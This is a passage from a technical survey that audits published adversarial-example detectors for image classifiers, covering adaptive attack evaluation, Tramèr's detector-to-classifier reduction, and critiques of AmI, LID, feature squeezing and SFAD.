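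Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, which checks the classifier's answers, gets nearly all of its protection from training on adaptive attacks. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, PGD attacks aimed at both the classifier and the verifier got past the verifier 53.8% of the time. Removing the adaptive training raised that rate to 99.8% and lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.010.

Their three L∞ attacks agree closely, but this is weaker support than agreement between three separate attacks would normally be, because PGD, APGD and the refined AutoAttack images all rely on similar gradient steps against the same objective. Carlini and colleagues advise against running several nearly identical attacks for this reason.

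The L2 attack may have succeeded far less often on STL-10 than on CIFAR-10 largely because STL-10 images are larger. They are 96 by 96 pixels, and changing every pixel value in one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 5.2. The L2 budget of 3.0 is therefore tighter than the L∞ budget at that size, but looser for the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10. The verifier may therefore be no better at detecting unfamiliar attacks on STL-10.

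*GraphRectify* uses four attacks that try to fool the classifier and detector together: fast gradient sign, PGD with 20 steps, a Carlini-Wagner variant with 40, and a version of APGD with 100. All methods in a comparison face the same images and random starting points, so none can benefit from a luckier draw. These step counts are low by Carlini and colleagues' standards. The APGD results deserve the most weight, and a test with 200 steps would show whether 100 were enough even for that attack.

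#### A fall in AUC described as robustness

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors for models that match images with text. The k-NN detector measures the distance from an image's internal representation to its ten nearest clean neighbours. The LID detector measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The adaptive attack subtracts one tenth of the detector's measurement from the attack's main objective.

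The figures below are AUCs on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. CLIP, ALBEF and TCL are the models under attack.

| Detector and model | Part of the model attacked | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, CLIP (convolutional) | Image representation | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| k-NN, ALBEF | Image representation | 0.998 | 0.514 |
| LID, CLIP (convolutional) | Image representation | 0.985 | 0.838 |
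| LID, CLIP (transformer) | Image representation | 0.994 | 0.316 |
| LID, ALBEF | Combined image and text | 0.743 | 0.898 |
| LID, TCL | Combined image and text | 0.847 | 0.918 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust. Some of the LID results support this, but an AUC of 0.514 is close to random guessing. The paper reports these results only as AUCs. A detector with an AUC of 0.316 can catch at most a third of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and it may catch none.

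In the last two rows, the detector did better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one. An informed attacker would use the ordinary attack instead, so the higher figures aren't evidence of the detector's strength. The fixed weight of one tenth may have been a poor choice for these models. Part of the change could also come from the detector's settings, because the adaptive tests on ALBEF and TCL compared each image with a batch of 32 clean ones instead of 64. The researchers also ran selective gradient descent, which avoids the fixed weight, and again described GeoDetect as robust.

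#### Detectors that judge batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a whole batch of images differs from clean data. It combines a statistic that compares how widely the network's internal responses are spread with one that compares how those responses vary when random noise is added to each image. The adaptive attack is designed to fool the classifier while reducing whichever statistic the detector uses. The results are for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255 and a threshold set to reject about 5% of clean batches.

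| Share of adversarial batches detected | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adaptive PGD, 10 images | Adaptive PGD, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise only | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The spread statistic looked perfect against ordinary PGD, but its performance fell furthest when the attack targeted it. Combining it with the noise statistic helped a lot, perhaps because the attacker then had to suppress both signals at once, or because the combined objective was harder to optimise. Testing USAD on the images made to evade each statistic separately could show which explanation is right.

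Larger batches restored USAD's detection rate to 100%, but every image in those batches was adversarial. An attacker who knows that the detector judges batches can hide adversarial images among clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested such mixtures with ordinary PGD. When 40 of the 50 images in a batch were clean, USAD detected only 35% of the batches. Mixing in clean images lowered USAD's detection rate more than the gradient attack did, and it requires no knowledge of the detector's parameters. A full adaptive test would combine the gradient attack with mixed batches.

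### Testing what secrecy adds

If the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds where the zero-knowledge attack failed, the limited-knowledge test comes next. It measures the transfer rate, the share of images made against the attacker's substitute that also fool the real classifier and detector.

Carlini and Wagner tested the extra-class detector this way on MNIST. They split the training data in half and trained one protected network on each half. The attacker had all the parameters of one network and attacked the other. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with two unprotected networks.

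| Networks | Success against the hidden network | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 98% | 5.1 |
| Protected by the extra class | 98% | 5.3 |

The comparison with unprotected networks is essential because it shows how much protection the detector itself adds. Attacking a hidden network without a detector took a mean distortion of 5.1, and adding a secret detector raised this by only 4%, to 5.3. An attacker with full knowledge of the protected network needed only 2.26, so nearly all of the extra difficulty came from hiding the classifier.

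The confidence of the adversarial examples also affects how well they transfer. For the detector attached to an inner layer, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker access to the classifier but not the detector. On MNIST, examples that barely fooled the substitute worked against the real system 84% of the time. Higher-confidence examples worked 98% of the time but had 28% more distortion. An evaluator who tried only the low-confidence examples would have overestimated how much hiding the detector helps.

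Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking several substitutes at once, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool a model the attacker hasn't seen. They suggest choosing a substitute as similar to the target as possible. If the evaluator only wants to check whether a gradient attack has missed something, the substitute can be trained on the same data as the target, but a limited-knowledge attacker has to collect separate data.

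The attacker may not need much training data. For the kernel density detector, Carlini and Wagner gave the defender the first 95% of the MNIST training data and the attacker the remaining 5%, roughly 3,000 images. The attacker used these images to build a substitute density estimate, and the attack still succeeded with no more distortion than when the attacker had the real detector. The perfect-knowledge attack had already worked with a sample of just 100 training images, which suggested that a small sample might be enough.

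Secrecy helped the dropout detector slightly more. On MNIST, images made against a substitute fooled the real system 90% of the time, and raising the mean distortion by 15%, from 3.68 to 4.23, increased this to 98%. Even an attacker with perfect knowledge had to find images that worked on many random versions of the network, and such images tend to work on a separately trained network too. Carlini and Wagner count this in the detector's favour because randomness made an attack with full knowledge almost as hard as one without it.

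## Checking a claim against what robust classifiers achieve

Strong adaptive attacks are hard to design, and when one fails, the evaluator may not know why. Tramèr offers a check that requires no new attack and uses only error rates that many papers already report. He proved that anyone with a robust detector could turn it into a robust but very slow classifier. Researchers have carefully measured robust classifiers for years, so if the derived classifier would be far better than any they have built, the detector's reported performance is probably overstated.

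### From a detector to a classifier

The classifier and detector together form one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system's robust risk with detection at distance ε, written β, counts both failures on clean images and successful attacks. By Tramèr's theorem, one can convert this system into a classifier that never rejects, has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2, and is at least as accurate as the system on clean images.

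It handles an input z as follows:

1. Give z to the system. If the system accepts z, return its label.
2. If the system rejects z, search every input within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker changes a clean image x by at most ε/2, and the new classifier mislabels the result, z. There are three possible explanations:

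- The system accepted z and mislabelled it. Since z is within ε of x, the system fails on x.
- The system rejected z, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. The distance from x to z is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from z to x′, so x′ is within ε of x. The system fails on x again.
- The search found nothing. But x is itself within ε/2 of z, so the system must reject the clean image x, which also counts as a failure.

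If the new classifier fails on an image at ε/2, the system fails on the same image at ε, so the classifier's robust risk at ε/2 cannot exceed β. The distance halves because the attacker's change and the classifier's search can each move the image by up to ε/2, for a total of ε.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's changes correspond to errors. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If one or two digits change, the receiver sees a mixture of 0s and 1s and knows there was an error. If only one digit changed, the receiver can also correct the message by choosing the nearer of the two valid ones. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

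The search makes the new classifier impractical. For an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. But the construction needs no extra training data, because it uses the trained system as it is. Any proof that robust classification requires a certain amount of data therefore applies to detection at twice the distance. (For a similar result about the trade-off with clean accuracy, Tramèr prints half the distance, but his theorem gives twice.)

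### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. For each input z, the new system searches within ε/2 of z for an input that the classifier labels differently from z. If it finds one, it rejects z. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label for z.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels every image within ε/2 of a clean image x. The system then accepts x. If it also accepts an altered image z within ε of x, every image within ε/2 of z must have the same label as z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so its label is correct and matches the label of z. The system's robust risk with detection at ε is therefore no higher than the classifier's robust risk at ε/2.

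Converting in this direction lowers clean accuracy. The detector rejects a clean image if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 a different label, so it answers correctly only on clean images where the classifier is robust. Tramèr gives about 79% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 in 2022 without outside training data. A detector built from that classifier would be robust on at least 79% of images at 8/255, but it would reject or mislabel about 21% of clean images.

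### Converting published error rates

Few papers on detectors report robust risk with detection, but a reader can often bound it:

robust risk with detection ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error.

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that the detector misses. The clean error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels. The detector's false-positive rate and FNR must come from the same threshold.

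The sum usually overstates the risk because it can count one image twice and treats every image as if the attack had fooled the classifier. For attack B, which fooled the classifier on 500 of 1,100 images and got past the detector on 300 of those, the sum is 5% + 60% + 9% = 74%, but the actual figure is 40%. Replacing the FNR with the share of all images on which the attack fooled both, 27%, brings the sum down to 41%. Overstating the risk makes the paper's claim look weaker than it is, so the check is easier for the detector to pass.

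Tramèr's main example is a detector from *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020). At each layer of the network, the detector finds the stored images whose internal responses are nearest to those of the new image, and tests whether their labels fit the classifier's answer. It then combines the results from all the layers. Raghuram and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack against detectors that rely on nearest neighbours.

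On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 4, the detector missed at most 19% of the adaptive attacks while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. The classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. The robust risk with detection is therefore at most 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. If that were true, the construction would give a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

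The comparison is fair even though a false-positive rate of 20% is much higher than the 1% that Raghuram and colleagues give as a typical setting, because the theorem holds at every threshold. A reader with the whole ROC curve can therefore use the point where the sum of the two error rates is smallest.

Their MNIST result is even harder to believe. The detector missed at most 5% of attacks at an L2 budget of 8.9, again with a false-positive rate of up to 20%. That budget is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8, which the detector would usually accept because it is a normal image. The adaptive attack evidently failed to find these easy adversarial examples.

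A paper that reports only an AUC gives neither error rate. Let s be the smallest value of FPR + FNR at any threshold. If the sum never falls below s, the detection rate at a false-positive rate f is at most 1 − s + f, which limits the area under the curve to 1 − s²/2. Combining this with the best possible case gives

1 − AUC ≤ s ≤ √(2(1 − AUC)).

For an AUC of 0.90, s could be anywhere from 10% to 45%. With a clean error of 5%, the formula then gives a robust accuracy between 50% and 85%, and there is no way to tell which value in that range to compare with the classifiers. Tramèr left such papers out because he could not derive a useful bound from them. An AUC of 0.99 narrows the range of s to between 1% and 14%, but few adaptive evaluations report an AUC that high.

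### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and concluded that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. The table shows six of the 14: LID, Mahalanobis, and the detectors of Miller and colleagues (2019), Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), Roth and colleagues (2019) and Jha and colleagues (2019).

| Detector | Dataset and distance ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Robust accuracy of the comparison classifier at ε/2 |
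|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | At least 30% | 55% |

The detectors of Roth et al. and Jha et al. are the two exceptions. Their claims are weaker than what classifiers already achieved at half the distance, so the check gives no reason to doubt them. But a weak evaluation can also produce a modest figure, so passing the check is not evidence that the claims are true.

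"Far beyond" is too strong for a few of the 12. One ImageNet detector had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 7%, compared with 5% for the classifier. For Tramèr's MNIST entry from Grosse and colleagues, the figures are 98% and 94%. Yet Carlini and Wagner had evaded Grosse and colleagues' extra-class detector on every MNIST image they tried. A detector can therefore fail completely even when its claimed accuracy is only slightly above the best classifier's, so the size of the excess is a poor measure of how weak the detector is.

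Tramèr chose the 14 detectors partly because their papers gave figures he could convert, so 12 out of 14 is not an estimate of the proportion of published claims that are implausible.

#### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof, for each image it covers, that no attack within the perturbation limit succeeds. Because weak attacks cannot inflate its reported robustness, it is a good test of whether detectors can withstand perturbations about twice as large as classifiers can. Tramèr compared a certified detector from Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) with a certified classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2020), both on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit.

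| Detector's budget ε | Certified detector at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures agree to within two percentage points. The theorem does not guarantee this agreement, because slow computation can help with certification. Given enough time, one could certify any classifier by checking every image within the budget. The match suggests that, with current methods, adding a reject option does little more than double the distance covered when weak attacks are not a factor.

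### Why a failed check is not a refutation

A detector's claim could be true even if it implies a classifier better than any known one. The derived classifier is extremely slow, and perhaps slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this because adversarial training already produces networks that correctly label 100% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but do much worse on new images, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computing power. He accepts that the question is open, and says that a detector's designers can claim a breakthrough in classification if they do so explicitly and expect scrutiny.

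Theorists have constructed artificial tasks on which a robust classifier exists but no efficient method can learn it. On those tasks, the theorem does not rule out learning a robust detector efficiently.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defence that computes after it receives the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model within the same limits. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and a specially constructed task in which each question has many valid answers. The result weakens the general idea that extra computation at test time cannot help, but it does not show that it would help an image classifier. The paper also cites a 2022 evaluation of image defences that do extra computation on each input, none of which was more robust than ordinary defences against adaptive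 attacks.

The check is also harder to interpret because many of the surveyed papers tested only fixed attacks, such as an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier. Tramèr treated their detection rates as estimates of the worst case. But a claim to detect only those particular attacks implies nothing about robust classifiers, so for these papers a failed check may just mean that nobody tried to evade the detector.

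The proof also requires a distance for which going from x to x′ through z is never shorter than going directly. L2 and L∞ meet this requirement, but the size of an adversarial patch (a small area in which the attacker may change the pixels in any way) does not. If an attacker puts a patch in one corner of an image and the search then changes a patch in the opposite corner, the result differs from the original in two separate places rather than in a single patch of twice the size. The detector's claim about single patches does not cover this image, so the second case of the proof fails.

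### The comparison with 2026 records

The check depends on knowing how good robust classifiers are, and they have improved since 2022. The main source is *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack and invites adaptive attacks where AutoAttack may have overestimated it. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) gives the following figures for the most robust classifier on each of the leaderboard's four tracks.

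| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave a record of about 67% robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit, so the chart captions in *VanillaBench* that put the highest at 64% cannot be right. The newest classifiers on the leaderboard date from 2024, so a better one may exist elsewhere. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different classifier as first on CIFAR-10, which is another reason to give the date when quoting a record.

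These budgets rarely match the distance the check needs, but the record at a smaller distance is an upper limit on the record at a larger one. A classifier robust at 10/255 is also robust at 8/255, so if none exceeds 75.3% at 8/255, none can exceed it at 10/255. The claim for the Mahalanobis detector implies 81% at 10/255. This was 22 percentage points above the comparison classifier in 2022, and it is still at least 5.7 points above the record at that distance.

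Three other claims also exceed a record set at a smaller distance, including one about a CIFAR-10 detector from Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019).

| Detector | Implied accuracy of a classifier | Comparison classifier in Tramèr's survey | Upper limit from the 2026 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 81% at L∞ 10/255, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 75.3% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | 80% at L∞ 13/255, CIFAR-10 | 44% | 75.3% |
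| Yin and colleagues | 90% at L2 0.85, CIFAR-10 | 66% | 87.3% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 76% at L∞ 5/255, ImageNet | 30% | 62.1% |

If anything, the limits are too generous. About a quarter of the classifiers on the CIFAR-10 L∞ track used extra training data, while Tramèr's construction needs only the data the detector used.

The ImageNet claim for Ma and Liu's 2019 detector may now be plausible. It implied 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, against 55% for the comparison classifier. The current record holder has 62.1% accuracy at 4/255 and 78.8% on clean images, so its accuracy at 1/255 lies between the two and could well exceed 68%. The detector's CIFAR-10 claim still looks implausible, because it implies 96% at 2/255 and no classifier on the CIFAR-10 L∞ track exceeds about 95.2% even on clean images.

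The claim from Raghuram and colleagues for their detector can't be checked directly against the leaderboard, because it implies 56% accuracy at an L2 distance of 2 and the only L2 record is 87.3% at 0.5. But accuracy falls quickly between those distances. *SDM* (2026) reports attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that succeeded about 38% of the time at 0.5, 73% at 1.0 and 99% at 2.0. The record holder is much more robust than that network at 0.5, but its accuracy would have to fall far more slowly to still be 56% at 2.0.

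An evaluation with strong adaptive attacks usually passes the check easily. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier accepted 57% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so its robust accuracy with detection is below 50%. That is well under the 79% that a classifier had reached at 4/255 by 2022.

### Systems that use the reverse construction

In response to the theorem, some researchers have built the detector that its converse describes, but replaced the exhaustive search with a quick gradient search. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier and then rejected any image for which PGD could find a different label within 2/255. At a budget of 8/255, they report a robust accuracy of 44.8% without rejection and 63.4% with it.

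The gain may be much smaller. In a separate comparison of attacks on an adversarially trained network with rejection, they report only 45.8% for the strongest attack. They do not explain the difference, so rejection could have added anything from 1 to 19 percentage points.

Palumbo and colleagues got a higher figure, 73.9%, from a system that also trains on the test images it has to label, including any an attacker has altered. They noted that this was below Tramèr's 79% and took that as support for their evaluation. The support is limited, because the theorem applies to a fixed detector and theirs changes with the images it receives.

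Raghuram was one of the two lead researchers on the reply from Chen and colleagues. Their detector also rejects images close to a change of label, but only those within about 1.4/255, a threshold chosen to reject about 5% of correctly labelled clean images. With the stronger of their two base classifiers, its robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 was 57.1% at 8/255 and 21.9% at 16/255, and both figures pass the check by a wide margin.

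The 57.1% is close to the 56% from Raghuram's earlier detector, but the earlier claim was far stronger because it covered much larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74, while the earlier claim covered distances up to 4. The later detector had an adversarially trained classifier and faced a much more restricted attacker, yet it did no better, which adds to the doubts about the earlier result.

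Chen and colleagues also generalised the converse to their own measure, which counts rejecting an image altered by up to αε as an error. A classifier robust at distance (1 + α)ε/2 is enough to build a detector that meets this stricter standard at ε. This reduces to Tramèr's result when α = 0. At α = 1, the construction starts from a classifier already robust at ε, so the detector has no advantage over it.

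The search argument also works in the other direction. If a detector meets the stricter standard, searching within (1 − α)ε/2 of the altered image recovers the right label, and the resulting classifier is robust at (1 + α)ε/2. Readers should therefore compare a result at ε = 8/255 and α = 0.5 with classifiers at 6/255 instead of 4/255.

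## Auditing published detector evaluations

Most people who read a paper on a detector will never attack the detector themselves. They can still check how its designers tested it, and they can often work out what the results would be without a particular fault. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. What information could the attack use? The attack's objective answers this better than a label such as "white-box". If the attack used only the classifier, the result belongs to the zero-knowledge tier.
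2. Which examples does the detection rate cover? It should cover the attacks that fooled the classifier, and the paper should also say what share of attacks did so.
3. Where did the threshold and the other settings come from? The designers should have fixed them all before testing and used the same ones for every attack.
4. What was the false-positive rate on separate clean images, at the same settings that gave the detection rate?
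5. Did the attack search for a wrong label and acceptance on the same image?
6. What remains of the claim after each correction?

A paper's published numbers sometimes give only a range for the joint success rate, the share of attacked images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. If the classifier mislabels a share m of the attacked images and the detector accepts a share a of the same images, the joint success rate lies between max(0, m + a − 1) and min(m, a). If a paper gives only the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 2 × (1 − accuracy). When a fault can't be corrected from the published numbers, the right entry is "unknown", since a detector that hasn't been tested properly may still work.

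### AmI and a setting that varied with the attack

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, a detector that protects a face-recognition network. AmI uses neurons tied to facial features such as the eyes and nose. To find the nose neurons, the researchers replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed, then copied one nose onto many faces and noted which neurons stayed the same. They selected the neurons that met both conditions. AmI runs a second copy of the network in which the feature neurons are stronger and the others weaker, and it rejects an image if the two copies identify different people. The paper reported that AmI caught 94% of attacks, averaged over seven kinds, and rejected 9.91% of clean images.

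Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that AmI is not robust. His attack picks a wrong name at random and uses only the original network to make an adversarial example that the network gives that name with high confidence. If AmI rejects the example, the attack tries another name. It eventually succeeded on every image within an L∞ limit of 0.01. The AmI paper had stated no limit, so Carlini used one that AmI's designers gave him privately.

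Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence. It makes each image without using AmI, but uses AmI's decisions to choose which image to keep. The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt on a typical image had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.7%, so an attacker with a single blind submission would usually fail. The 0% detection rate applies to an attacker who can keep trying, either on a private copy of the system or by sending it queries. The designers' 94% and Carlini's 0% could both be accurate for the attackers each paper describes.

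*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) and *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) later reran the two experiments. Both papers concentrated on β, a setting that controls how much AmI strengthens the feature neurons. In the released code, AmI multiplies a neuron's value by 2.15 − e^(−x/β), where x is how far the value lies above the minimum, in standard deviations. At x = 3, the multiplier is 1.20 with the default β of 60 and 1.60 with a β of 5.

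Ma and Ye could not reproduce the published detection rates with the default β, but could match them exactly by choosing a different β for almost every attack.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Rerun with β = 60 | β that matched the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image, two versions | 97% and 98% | 19% and 40% | 8 for both |
| Glasses added to the face, two versions | 85% and 85% | 36% and 44% | 19 and 16.5 |
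| Fast gradient sign | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterated fast gradient sign | 90% | 61% | 14 |

The auditors conclude that the high detection rates came from tuning β. The match is strong evidence for this, although software differences may also have contributed. The auditors also found that AmI's decisions changed with the operating system and the deep-learning library, but they show this for only a handful of images.

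A defender doesn't know in advance which attack is coming, so they cannot choose β to suit it. Question 4 also becomes hard to answer. Tao and colleagues reported a 9.91% false-positive rate on clean images, so Ma and Ye's criticism that the original test set contained only adversarial examples and overlooked false positives is wrong as stated. However, it is unclear whether that rate and the 94% detection rate came from the same β.

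Ma and Ye used Carlini's code to generate 6,705 attacked images and ran AmI on them with two values of β.

| | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a published result | 4,264 | 6,705 |
| Images that fooled the original network | 13 | 1,320 |
| Of those, rejected by AmI | 10 | 1,320 |
| Images that the original network labelled correctly | 4,251 | 5,385 |
| Of those, rejected by AmI | 10 | 4,948 |

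With β at 5, AmI caught every attack that fooled the network, but it also rejected 92% of the images from failed attacks, which the network still labelled correctly. This suggests that AmI at this setting would reject a large share of ordinary photographs, although 92% is not a false-positive rate in the usual sense because it was measured on attacked images.

The 2023 paper had used the same change of β to rebut Carlini, arguing that AmI could still detect his attack. But the images it tested, of which the 2025 version has three, were ones that had evaded AmI with β at 60. An attacker facing the new setting would rerun the search and keep images that evaded that setting. Ma and colleagues also object that Carlini counted only the detector's misses. He did, but an attacker with repeated tries would do the same.

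Correcting these faults leaves little of the original claim. At its default setting, AmI offers no protection against an attacker who can retry a few dozen times. Its detection rate against a single attempt, at one fixed β with a known false-positive rate, is unknown.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality and The Odds are Odd

LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) is a neighbour-based detector from 2018. Its designers reported detection results as AUCs and also tried their own adaptive attack, which failed.

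In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone and found that LID could not detect them. They report 5% accuracy for the defence on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). An attacker who knows about LID could have used the same images, so the designers' adaptive attack must have been far from the strongest available. A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness unless someone has also tried a high-confidence attack on the classifier alone.

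LID's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence, although the LID paper argued that it was hard to evade. Many later papers use LID as a baseline. It is trained on adversarial examples, and its results in these papers depend heavily on which attacks the training includes. In an ImageNet comparison by Yun and colleagues, its AUC against PGD was 98.1% when its training included PGD and 52.6% when it did not.

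Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, reran LID on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 7.3%. LID detected 96.8% of PGD attacks, 64.5% of Carlini-Wagner attacks and 55.0% of high-confidence attacks. The last figure is well above what the 5% accuracy would suggest, but LID had trained on the high-confidence attack in this experiment and still missed 45% of those attacks.

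*The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 paper by Roth and colleagues, proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's raw outputs change. If the image is adversarial, the outputs tend to shift back towards the correct label. The paper reported a detection rate of about 99% on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 1%. Later that year, *Are Odds Really Odd?*, by Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, presented an attack that makes an adversarial image's raw outputs resemble those of a clean image. It cut the detection rate to about 2%, even at a false-positive rate of 5%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues also bypassed the detector in their 2020 paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

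This detector had passed Tramèr's comparison with robust classifiers, so an audit should not end with that check.

### Feature squeezing and accuracy on a balanced test set

Feature squeezing makes simplified copies of an image by rounding the colours to a few levels and by smoothing. *Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, summarises the original results. The detector was 99.74% accurate against fast gradient sign and JSMA attacks. A simplified version of the detector was 98.80% accurate on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against several Carlini-Wagner attacks. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

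An accuracy of 87.50% on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images means the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to 25%. It doesn't show how the 25% is split between them, or whether the adversarial images included attacks that had failed to fool the classifier.

A test published in 2017 by He and colleagues avoided both problems. They drew 100 test images, dropped any that the classifier got wrong, and attacked the rest with full knowledge of the detector. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier mislabeled the image and the detector's score stayed below a fixed threshold. Rounding provides no useful gradient, so the attack followed the gradients of the original and smoothed versions, then checked the rounded version separately. It started from several random alterations of each image and kept the successful result nearest to the original. Every attack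 in the table succeeded, so the results differ only in distortion.

| Mean L2 distortion of successful attacks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No squeezing | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with rejection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The detector does poorly on CIFAR-10 at any threshold. The attacked images scored 0.168 on average and their clean originals scored 0.225, so the detector rated the attacked images as less suspicious on average.

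In that column, evading the whole detector took less distortion than defeating rounding alone. But an image that evades the whole detector must get similar probabilities from every version, so it will nearly always defeat rounding too. The search against rounding must therefore have failed to find the nearest adversarial example. The other averages may be too high for the same reason.

On MNIST, feature squeezing more than tripled the distortion, to 4.76. He et al. call this distortion very small, but it is above about 3.8, where people can begin to notice the changes. The experiment did not measure how well feature squeezing protects when distortion is held to a tighter limit.

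The protection also varies with the classifier. In the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues, feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 caught 4.2% of ordinary PGD attacks while rejecting 5.1% of clean images, which is slightly worse than rejecting images at random.

### SFAD and the tests left for later

The 2021 paper by Aldahdooh and colleagues introduces a detector called SFAD. It trains a small network on the output of each of the classifier's last three layers, then trains another network on their combined results. SFAD rejects an image if one of these networks has low confidence in its prediction, or if the final network predicts a different class from the classifier.

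The SFAD paper states that it tests only zero-knowledge attackers and leaves limited and perfect knowledge to future work. It assumes that SFAD's combination of several checks would make an informed attack very hard. Earlier work by He and colleagues is evidence against that assumption. They combined three of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017, rejecting an image if any of the three did. On CIFAR-10, the mean distortion needed for a successful attack rose only from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three. Images made to evade one detector often evaded another. For example, 96% of those built against a separate detector network also got past the kernel density detector. But these three detectors were not designed to work together, and the result does not prove that SFAD would fail.

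SFAD's main results count an attacked image as safe if the detector rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly, so they measure joint success. The paper also gives detection rates for only the attacks that fooled the classifier. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Attack | Safe, over all attempts | Detected, over attacks that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
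| Carlini-Wagner | 90.0% | 87.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 57.9% | 57.7% |
| High-confidence Carlini-Wagner | 56.0% | 40.3% |

Almost every PGD attack fooled the classifier, so including the failed ones hardly changes the result. The high-confidence attack failed on 26% of images, and including those failures makes the result look 16 percentage points better.

The perturbation budgets also favour the detector. Most of the PGD tests allow changes of at least 0.05, or about 13/255, and SFAD did better as the changes got larger. In a comparison at 0.03 and 0.06, its average detection rate against PGD fell to 41%.

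Other results raise more serious doubts. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained two separate CIFAR-10 classifiers, attacked those, and sent the resulting images to the protected system. This attacker doesn't have the real classifier, so they should do worse than one who does.

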